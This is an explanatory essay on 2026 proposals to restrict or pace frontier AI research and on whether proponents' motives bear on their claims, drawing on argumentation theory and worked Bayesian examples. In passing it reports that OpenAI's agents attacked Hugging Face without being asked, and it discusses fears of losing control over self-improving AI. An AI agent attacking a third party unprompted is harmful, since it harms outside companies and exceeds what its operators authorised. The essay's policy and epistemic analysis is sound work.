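# Are calls to restrict AI research on safety grounds justified, and are they made in bad faith?

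## What do the proposals ask for, and what are their proponents accused of?

Since 2023, scientists, company heads, employees, campaigners and politicians have asked for limits on the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI). They fear a catastrophe if people lose control of AI systems, or if criminals use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some want to slow development down, others want an inspection before each new step, and some want to ban part of the research permanently. Critics argue that the proposals would do damage by delaying a useful technology or letting China take the lead. They also accuse the proponents of seeking profit, influence or attention. Either criticism could be true while the other is false, so the two need separate evidence.

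Most of the argument concerns large AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Developers train a model with an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts data well (pretraining, the long first stage) or scores highly on tasks (reinforcement learning, which usually comes later). A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can run and modify it. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.

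Two more terms come up constantly in the disputes of 2026. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, and it comes in degrees. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models already write most of the code at the major AI companies. In the full version, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. Superintelligence means, roughly, AI that outdoes people at most intellectual work. The imprecision of that definition becomes a problem when the term is used in a law.

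### What a rule could limit

A law or agreement could restrict AI at several points between an idea and a finished product, starting with research. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning the development and deployment of superintelligence, and halting advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a review process in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A proposed treaty would also ban some AI research.

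The sponsors' definition of superintelligence is wider than press accounts suggest. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. The sponsors' summary also covers systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The frontier models of late 2026 are arguably close to meeting this definition. If so, the ban would affect present products as well as future ones.

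A limit on training stops people from building bigger systems but leaves them free to think and to experiment on small models. The standard example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

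Before selling a finished model, a company can also use it to help design the next one. Limits on such internal use were a minor theme until 2026. Amodei now wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build a more capable successor, as Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Such a rule works only if somebody can tell which of a company's many uses of its own model count as AI research. Outside researchers ran into this difficulty in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which favours a ceiling on risk enforced by independent assessors. Those assessors would have to recognise the interactions in which AI is automating AI research.

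Limits on release are the most familiar kind of restriction, since aircraft already face them. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework under which a government agency could block or withdraw a model that poses unacceptable risk, and Amodei named the US aviation regulator as the precedent. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and have either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in spending on AI research. Even without such a law, the US government invoked national security earlier in 2026 to block new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied until officials reversed the orders, according to CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

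None of these proposals would forbid researchers to publish their findings. The closest is Amodei's call for strong security around model weights and "algorithmic secrets", which appears in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He worries that Chinese developers will obtain American companies' methods, and the measure would not stop a university researcher from writing a paper.

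"Research restriction" here means any rule or agreement that slows the development of more capable AI, including limits on research, training or internal use. The term does not cover rules that restrict only release, although a company has less reason to build a model it cannot sell.

### From a six-month pause to a waiting period

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023 and collected 31,810 signatures. What the signatories wanted was a pause, meaning a halt to a defined kind of training or research for a set time or until a condition is met. It had to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors; if the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should step in with a moratorium. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed. Among the leaders of AI companies only Elon Musk did, according to the reference page *What open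 letters have been written about AI safety?*

In October 2025 the same institute went much further and called, in a new statement, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support for it. Over 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, described it in its newsletter.

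In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, wrote about a coordinated pause in which each laboratory could check that its rivals had really stopped or slowed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories in one count and 1,224 a day after publication. They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Their only request was that the US government support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

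Pacing here means slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked for the means to do this later, not for anyone to start now. Much of the coverage left out this distinction. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development, and CNA described a petition to slow the release of the most advanced models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly reported that the signatories were calling for neither a stop nor a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and likewise told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

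The signatories disagree about what should follow. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed the same text said he was not in favour of stopping. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is. In a rough tally he passes on, 546 people at Anthropic signed, or 9.8 per cent of its staff, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between Anthropic and the others is too large for that to explain. Many signatories are senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

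Amodei had signed too, and on 12 September he went further in an essay of his own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. Since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. And in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

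- Each frontier company gives continuing, employee-like access to embedded evaluators, outside testers who check its models, its training processes and whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
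- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he said the extra time should go into alignment, testing, more careful operations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump did not. He told the United Nations that month that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

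The September essay was thin on what a law should contain. On 30 November Amodei supplied an outline, with five principles for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names them, and the fullest account of how they would work is in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report:

- Companies would assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
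- A government body, or a third party with government approval, would test and audit models. Authorities could block the release, internal use or training of a model that poses unacceptable risk.
- Companies would admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
- A model with a large gain in capability would wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
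- A model at a given level of capability would have to meet the safety and security standards for that level. If it failed, authorities could stop its training or deployment.

The audits, waiting period and capability standards are research restrictions because each could delay development. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators mostly produce information. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they obey the rules.

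He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But a 60-day wait is a pause in the ordinary sense, even though it halts only one use of one model while the company's other work continues. His disagreement with people who want a pause is therefore largely about scope.

Anthropic also announced steps of its own. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Smaller internal research continued. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to the company.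 It is also trying out a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with research on more capable successors, with safety and security work exempt. This wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to impose. The evidence for all of these steps is the company's own announcement. Outsiders can see a little more of what is happening with embedded evaluators. Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are letting evaluators in, but without the full "employee-like" access that was promised.

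Stanton (2026) commented on the timing in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, pointing out that Democrats, who are friendlier to regulation, take control of both houses of Congress in January. Anthropic's shares had also begun trading on the Nasdaq less than two weeks earlier.

### Who is asking

These people do not form a bloc, and a charge that fits some of them may miss the rest.

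Independent scientists such as Bengio and Russell signed the 2023 letter, and some of the most cited researchers in the world signed the 2025 statement. Current and former employees are a second group, and their views vary widely. An OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill by name, a position much more restrictive than their employers', and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning. Company heads include Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Musk.

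The proponents also include campaign groups and politicians. The Future of Life Institute, Pause AI and ControlAI work on AI, but the organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which supports keeping humans in charge of the technology, also include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Sanders and Casar are the most prominent of the politicians.

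Some of the sharpest criticism of each group comes from the others. In January 2026 Amodei complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had become the most prominent during 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion and calling for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Ten months later Casar answered the second pacing essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts, and Sanders said that when you are racing towards a cliff you hit the brakes. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* collects these replies along with one from two AI Futures Project researchers, who fear that Amodei's scheme would let companies carry on dangerously with official approval. These disagreements make it seem unlikely that the groups are part of one coordinated operation.

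### What the critics allege

One charge is that big companies seek to profit from regulation by asking for rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. The result is usually called regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made this charge after the second essay. Freedom Bunker reports his argument that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers let the incumbents write the rules and keep out competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, makes a milder complaint in the conservative *National Review*, that Amodei wants the government to apply his own proposed regulations to every frontier company.

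Another is advertising, since customers and investors who hear that a product may be dangerously powerful also hear that it is powerful. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" (the company's first sale of shares to the public) as one reading of the September essay, but he takes Amodei at his word.

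Critics also say that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harms that AI is doing now, for example to workers or to the targets of surveillance and fraud. Some suspect a covertly organised campaign, in which apparently independent warnings come from one source. Alberto raises that possibility about Coxon's resignation, but gives no evidence for it and calls it irrelevant to his argument.

It is easy to accuse a chief executive with a large shareholding of supporting restrictions for profit, but much harder to accuse a teachers' union or a senator whose bill would shut down the companies' main line of research. The company heads are aware of how their position looks. Altman said in July that any pacing must not "feel like regulatory capture" or like collusion among the laboratories, and Amodei's September essay lists hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture among the accusations he has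 faced.

Opponents of restriction also have large financial interests. Roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Rejecting arguments because the people making them have money at stake would also mean rejecting many arguments against slowing down.

### Four ways to be wrong about someone's motives

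People use "bad faith" for almost any suspicion about a speaker, and those suspicions would take quite different evidence to prove.

Malice is intending harm, or knowingly deceiving others for gain at their expense. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, comes close to alleging malice. In the passage that Alberto quotes, it treats Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep an American monopoly. Amodei does say openly that he wants to keep advanced chips from China. The charge would be one of malice if it added that the safety argument is a pretext for harming China.

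Arguing in bad faith means arguing for something on grounds one does not believe. A campaigner who cares only about extinction but talks to voters about jobs, because jobs poll better, would be arguing in bad faith even if he believed he was acting for everyone's good. The most specific accusation of this kind comes from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who agrees with many of Amodei's proposals. He says that Anthropic has used its influence for exactly one federal bill, an industry draft of October 2026. By his account, that draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. Bullock concludes that the company's lobbying fits a wish to race ahead with as little oversight as possible, whatever its chief executive writes. According to The Decoder's report on the June framework, Anthropic had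 backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, which is evidence against the broadest version of this accusation. But those bills were about disclosure, and Bullock's criticism is about the power to stop a company. He also names the test that would change his mind, which is for somebody to draft the strong bill that the essay describes and for Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

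Motivated reasoning means sincerely reaching a belief partly because it suits one's interests. Amodei is confident that careful work can make the risks very small. Zvi writes that he "has to take this position," because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models to set a good example. In this account Amodei believes what he says, but Zvi doubts that he would have noticed if it were false. The charge is hard to refute and nearly as hard to establish, because almost everyone with a job has beliefs that suit it.

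The remaining possibility is honest error, where people believe what they say for reasons unrelated to their interests, but are mistaken. Amodei treats the signatories of 2023 roughly this way. He thinks that a pause "made little sense" then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He does not suggest that anyone had a hidden purpose. The signatories could reply that a habit of coordination would have been useful by 2026, so whether they were mistaken is still open to argument.

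Whether a proposal is sound and whether its proponent is sincere are separate questions, and evidence about one does not settle the other. A proposal may be sound and its proponent well-meaning. It may also be sound when the motive is bad: a company could ask for audits purely to burden its competitors, and the audits could still catch a dangerous model. Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), a Chinese article on the employees' letter, describes a milder case, in which regulation would help the leading firms keep their position but the signatories have also seen capabilities grow faster than people can check and repair them. A sincere proponent may be wrong, as when a frightened scientist wins a ban that only moves the work to a less careful country. Or a proponent may knowingly push a bad idea because they stand to gain. If a leaked memo showed that Amodei wanted only to hobble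 his rivals, that would not settle whether a 60-day wait makes a disaster less likely.

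## When do a speaker's motives bear on whether the claim is true?

Many people would still think worse of the waiting period after reading such a memo. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian essayist, thought that people judge ideas by the motives behind them all the time. In a 1941 essay, which he later expanded, he attacked a crude form of this habit that he called Bulverism. A Bulverist assumes that someone is wrong and goes straight to explaining why they hold their belief. Lewis invented a founder, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replied that his father only said so because he was a man, and the boy concluded that "refutation is no necessary part of argument".

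Lewis gives the example of a man who does his accounts and finds that he has a large bank balance. His friends may suspect wishful thinking, but they can find out whether the money is there only by checking his figures, not by studying his state of mind. His wishes become relevant only if the figures are wrong, when they may help to explain the error. Lewis added that both sides of a dispute can dismiss each other by pointing to motives. In the AI debate, one person dismisses the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* as self-important, another dismisses the investors who disagree as greedy, and neither has looked at whether AI is close to automating AI research.

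The illustration supports Lewis's point because the friends can see the man's accounts. If he kept them locked away and wanted a loan, a sensible lender would care a good deal about his wishes, since his word would be the main evidence. Much of the philosophical dispute about motives depends on how much of the evidence the hearer can see.

### Is it a fallacy to attack a motive?

Textbooks call a reply that targets the speaker an ad hominem. The circumstantial kind rejects what someone says by pointing to their interests or situation. Many textbooks list it as a fallacy, but philosophers who have studied it closely disagree about whether it is one.

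Douglas Walton, who wrote books about ad hominem arguments, thought they were often reasonable. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) imagine a panel debate in which a politician favours using force over Kuwait. A journalist could object that he is just following the party line, that his opinion will win him votes, or that he has recently bought an enormous quantity of arms-industry stock. Krabbe and Walton call this the bias type of ad hominem. Oddly, they note, the complaint here is that the speaker's opinions fit his interests too well, whereas critics often try to catch a speaker in an inconsistency.

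Krabbe and Walton's main example is Wilma, who argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated and that action would cost too much. Bob points out that she sits on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob has made a good argument, at least if Wilma kept quiet about the connection, but one that people easily overrate. If Wilma had instead said that acid rain was a serious problem, Bob could have asked why she worked for a company that contributes to it. She is open to attack whichever side she takes, which is called the Houtlosser Dilemma after Peter Houtlosser, who pointed it out.

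Critics can likewise question Amodei's motives whichever position he takes. When he warns about AI, they see advertising or a plan to burden competitors. If he said that his models were harmless, they could say that he was protecting his revenue. Krabbe and Walton resolve this problem by letting the attack oblige the speaker to answer, provided that the speaker is able to. Wilma can reply that an independent agency reached the same conclusion, and Bob then has to respond to the agency's conclusion. The attack becomes fallacious when the attacker uses it to end the discussion, for example by claiming that a member of the politician's party could never judge the matter objectively. This is called poisoning the well, because it discounts in advance anything the speaker goes on to say.

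David Hitchcock (2006) goes further in *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* and denies that there is any distinct ad hominem fallacy. He borrows a strict definition of a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that people make fairly often and that tends to deceive, then looks at real examples. In one, a fur-industry official had attacked the actress Brigitte Bardot's campaign against seal hunting by listing her convictions for inciting hatred. A newspaper reader replied, with heavy irony, that the official was surely not thinking of profits. Hitchcock sees nothing wrong with this reply, since the reader opposed the hunt on other grounds and mentioned the official's interest only to damage his credentials, much as the official had damaged Bardot's.

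Another of Hitchcock's examples is closer to the AI dispute. In 2005 Howard Barker, a Canadian government scientist, told an audience that people with much to lose were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. When someone asked what he wanted them to conclude, he answered that the critics "are not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". Hitchcock later suggested to him by email that such remarks usually serve as a warning to scrutinise an argument, and Barker agreed that this had been his point.

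This is weaker support than Hitchcock needs. Barker's first answer was about the critics' motives, and he adopted the milder interpretation only after a philosopher offered it to him. Hitchcock accepts that using bias as proof of error would be a mistake, but he doesn't think people do it. Whether they do depends on how speakers reason and audiences respond, and experiments would settle that better than a few letters and a slide.

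In *Confidence in Argument*, Jonathan Adler (2006) calls an argument cogent if there is good reason to accept its premises and they support its conclusion. He sets out the view that the arguer's biases are irrelevant to cogency. On this view, it is a distraction to ask whether speakers hold a conclusion on the grounds they offer or out of prejudice, self-interest or wishful thinking. A lobbyist could present a cogent case for auditing AI companies without believing it.

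Adler still thinks facts about the speaker can be useful. He distinguishes the support an argument gives its conclusion from the hearer's confidence in the argument or the arguer. Many things can reasonably change that confidence, but they add to the support only if someone can state them as reasons that could serve as premises.

None of these philosophers thinks that a speaker's interest in a conclusion shows it to be false. They disagree about what counts as a fault in arguing. Walton looks at how people conduct the discussion, so the same remark about Wilma's job can be fair when it prompts a question and fallacious when it silences her. Hitchcock counts only mistakes in reasoning as fallacies, so he can find an insulting diversion reprehensible and still deny that it is a fallacy. On a view that Adler describes, cogency is the only thing to assess, so Bob's remark is irrelevant to the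 assessment, although Walton thinks it a valuable contribution.

A narrower disagreement matters more for AI. In a companion paper, *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, Hitchcock holds that someone who doubts a statement made on a person's say-so is responding to a statement, not to an argument. In *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, Patrick Bondy (2016) argues that this separates statements from arguments too cleanly, because people who argue often expect the hearer to take some of their premises on trust. If the speaker has a vested interest and the hearer knows nothing else about those premises, the hearer can justifiably refuse to accept them, and the argument then fails to persuade. Bondy seems to be right, since few arguments outside mathematics let the hearer check every premise.

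### What the hearer can check

People who accept a statement as testimony do so because they trust the speaker, whereas an argument gives them reasons they can examine for themselves. Nobody could manage without testimony. The philosopher H. H. Price, quoted in *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, estimated that in nine cases out of ten we give at least some credence to what we hear or read.

*Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments* (Bondy, 2015) distinguishes between rebutting a claim, which means giving reasons to think it false, and undercutting it, which means removing a reason to think it true. Showing that a witness has an interest in the matter only undercuts the claim, because an unreliable witness is not reliably wrong. Similarly, a stopped clock that shows noon is no evidence about whether it is noon.

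Undercutting works on premises but, in Bondy's view, not on the step from premises to conclusion, because a hearer who accepts that step on the speaker's word is not following an argument. He quotes another philosopher, Gary Jason, who says that people who are short of time and go by the speaker's character should admit that they are no longer evaluating an argument, only deciding whether to accept testimony.

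Once a hearer has the whole argument, the speaker matters much less. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI, imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. At first the hearer gives the geologist's claim a probability of 90 per cent and the boy's 10 per cent. Once both have presented full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, the geologist has at most a small advantage in credibility.

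Yudkowsky's explanation is causal. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. Someone who has not seen the arguments can take the experts' belief as evidence that the claim is true, but someone who fully knows the arguments learns little more from that belief. In symbols, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

The equation is only approximately true in practice, and the exceptions matter when the speaker has an interest in the claim. Experts are more likely to know of contrary evidence, which a hearer can't discover by examining only the evidence presented. An interested speaker may also know of such evidence and leave it out. Bondy reports Tracy Bowell and Justine Kingsbury's point that many arguments depend on an unstated premise that other things are equal, and a hearer who knows that the speaker enjoys tricking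 people has a reason to doubt that premise. The hearer also has to understand the argument; otherwise, in Yudkowsky's phrase, technical arguments are "just impressive noises". One reader commented under his essay that so many observations bear on global warming that an amateur will do worse by trying to check them than by trying to pick the right authority. The same is probably true of parts of the AI debate.

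Most warnings about AI mix testimony with argument. Amodei's September essay gives two reasons to slow down. One is the July attack on Hugging Face, which requires no trust in him because the victim was a separate company. The other, that AI is speeding up its own development, is partly testimony. Outsiders can measure released models, but they depend on Anthropic to tell them how much of its internal research its models do, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer. Anyone can examine the argument that these two reasons justify slowing down.

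The employees' statement also mixes inside information with claims that outsiders can judge. The employees are drawing on inside information when they say their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Their claim that no company wants to slow down alone is largely a point about competition, which an outsider can judge about as well as a signatory can. Opponents of restriction do the same. An executive who says that a 60-day wait would hand the lead to China may be relying partly on public evidence about Chinese models and partly on a private estimate of how much harm the wait would do.

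So a reader who distrusts Anthropic has reason to discount its internal figures heavily, but not to doubt that the attack took place. Embedded evaluators would help, since they could do for Anthropic what the independent agency did for Wilma, but they would help much less if the company chose and paid them.

But it is dangerously easy to discount testimony. *Debunking Biased Thinkers* (Ballantyne 2015) describes people who judge an opponent biased and then give the opponent's opinion less weight. They may do this to industry-funded climate researchers. The philosopher Hilary Putnam was unmoved by his colleague Robert Nozick's political disagreement, partly because he thought Nozick was biased. Third parties can look up who funds a researcher, but they would find it much harder to verify Putnam's judgment of Nozick, and Nozick could presumably have said the same about Putnam. A critic whose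 main evidence of someone's bias is that they disagree is engaging in Bulverism again.

A speaker's record is better evidence of reliability than a guess about their psychology. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to Yudkowsky. It considers "fast take-off", the idea that AI would go very quickly from modest abilities to overwhelming ones, and claims that great confidence in it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s because the arguments had significant gaps. Even judging Yudkowsky by his record, then, requires examining the arguments.

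### How far a warning should move an opinion

How much a speaker's interest weakens a warning as evidence can be measured with the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds that the claim is true by this ratio to give the updated odds. The figures that follow are invented.

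Suppose a hearer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested witness would warn of the danger with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.2 if it is not, since honest people make mistakes. A warning from this witness therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The odds become 4 to 9, and the probability rises to 4/13, or about 31 per cent.

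Now suppose the witness profits from alarm, and would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not. The warning is then only 1.125 times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 1.125 to 9 and the probability of danger rises from 10 per cent to about 11 per cent. The hearer is right to give the warning little weight, but the witness's interest does not justify lowering the probability below 10 per cent.

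A warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. A company might behave this way if it exaggerated imaginary dangers to make its product sound powerful and hid real ones because regulators might shut it down. If it would warn with probability 0.3 about a real danger and 0.6 about an imaginary one, its warning should lower the probability of danger from 10 per cent to about 5. But a critic who says this about an AI company needs evidence that it hides real dangers, not just that it profits from attention.

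The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Suppose an investor would call AI safe with probability 0.9 if the danger is not real and 0.8 if it is. Hearing the investor call AI safe should lower the probability that the danger is real only from 10 per cent to 9.

The arithmetic also helps with the Houtlosser Dilemma. A company that would warn with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 would keep quiet with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, so its silence would lower the 10 per cent to about 5. A critic who thinks the company's warnings mean almost nothing because it would nearly always issue them has to admit that its silence would have been informative. To dismiss both the warnings and the silence consistently, the critic must claim that the company would behave identically whatever the facts were, which is a strong claim about anyone.

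This doesn't settle the probabilities for a real person. Someone who already distrusts Amodei will choose numbers that make his warnings worthless, and an admirer will choose different ones. But they would at least be disagreeing about a specific question, which is how likely he would have been to give the same warnings if there were no danger.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Some people expect to suffer for giving a warning. An employee who thinks speaking out would wreck their career might warn with a probability of only 0.3 if the danger is real, and 0.02 if it is not. The warning is then 15 times as likely if the danger is real, which raises a hearer's probability of danger from 10 per cent to about 63 per cent. The employee would probably have kept quiet in either case, but the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities.

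| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no interest either way | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| Gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% |
| Loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 63% |
| Exaggerates false dangers and hides real ones | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5% |

Wilma would be a witness of this kind if she announced that acid rain was serious and her company stood to pay for the remedy. Krabbe and Walton describe a stranger case, in which a defence lawyer untangles complicated financial evidence and concludes that his own client is guilty. The judge dismisses the argument because the lawyer's task is to defend the client. The argument would be rather strong evidence of guilt, but courts have reasons for excluding it that are unrelated to whether its conclusion is true.

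It can be hard to tell whether a speaker gains or loses by making a claim. When the head of an AI company says that AI is dangerous, he invites regulation and may frighten customers, but he may also attract investors who want a stake in a powerful technology. A researcher who resigns gives up a salary but may gain an audience.

Even a real sacrifice is mainly evidence of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. The figure of 0.02 is right only if hardly anyone would wreck a career over a danger that does not exist. It should be higher in a community where mistaken alarm is common. At 0.15, the same warning would raise the hearer's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10 per cent to only 18 per cent.

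### When witnesses copy one another

Each additional signature on an open letter about AI is further evidence only to the extent that the signatory judged independently. Suppose a hearer thinks a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and each disinterested witness is four times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. One witness should raise the hearer's estimate to 31 per cent. A second who judges independently would raise it to 64 per cent, because the two ratios of 4 multiply to 16, and a third would bring it to about 88. If the second and third witnesses merely repeat what the first one said, the estimate should stay at 31 per cent.

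Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler is running, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. If it is night, there is a 9 per cent chance. Combining the two figures requires knowing how the facts are connected. In his example the sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, which accounts for the whole 9 per cent. Anyone who knows that the sprinkler is running therefore learns nothing more about the pavement from the time of day, and the chance stays at 90 per cent.

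Most real witnesses are somewhere between independent and identical. Suppose the second witness copies the first witness half the time and otherwise judges alone. Once the first has warned, the second will also warn with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not, a ratio of 1.5. The two warnings together raise the hearer's probability that the danger is real to 40 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if the witnesses were independent.

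The signatures on the employees' statement are not independent evidence, so the ratios for each signatory should not be multiplied. The signatories work for a small number of companies, many of them presumably talk to one another, and they all signed the same text. Their agreement need not be sinister, as seismologists also agree about an earthquake because they read the same instruments. If the signatories agree because they have seen the same internal results, those results are the evidence, and a government deciding how worried to be should ask to see them. Investors who all repeat that the fears are hype should not be counted as independent sources either.

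### Whom to trust with a rule

Critics also argue that a person's situation disqualifies them from the discussion. Krabbe and Walton took their title from such an attack. A retired Dutch general says the Netherlands should send ground troops to the Gulf, and his grandson answers that it's easy for him to say, since he won't have to go. Margaret Thatcher said something similar about people with secure jobs who wanted sanctions against South Africa. In the AI dispute, the target might be a tenured professor who calls for a pause and would lose little if it delayed a medical discovery.

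Krabbe and Walton reject such attacks in any discussion that aims to resolve a disagreement by argument. They cite Steven Lukes, who objected that the principle would stop most people from taking a moral stand on many issues. The principle would also silence people on both sides of the AI debate, since few people who want faster development would lose their jobs to it.

Motives are relevant when people are deciding whether to give someone power. Krabbe and Walton accept that questions about character are legitimate, within limits, in an election or in the cross-examination of a witness. Voters have good reason to ask them because they are choosing someone who will make decisions that nobody can yet foresee. Voters can't check the arguments for those decisions in advance, so what the candidate wants is some of the best evidence about what the candidate will do.

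The same goes for whoever administers a restriction on AI. Anyone can judge whether the waiting period that Amodei wants is a sensible length. But under his outline, somebody also has to decide whether a new model's gain in capability is large, whether a risk is unacceptable, and whether to extend the wait. A company that chose the auditors or wrote the definitions could make its rivals wait longer than it did. Its interest in doing so is a good reason not to give it the job, and worries about regulatory capture are most justified here.

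Opponents of restriction should face the same question. An official with a fortune in AI shares might never find a risk unacceptable. Governments aren't neutral either. Officials who can block a model on national-security grounds, as the US government did in 2026, could use that power against a company they dislike. In each case, legislators can address the problem without changing the rule itself. They can have someone else choose the auditors, make officials sell their shares, require the agency to publish its criteria, and let companies appeal to a court.

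## Are the dangers serious enough to justify restricting research?

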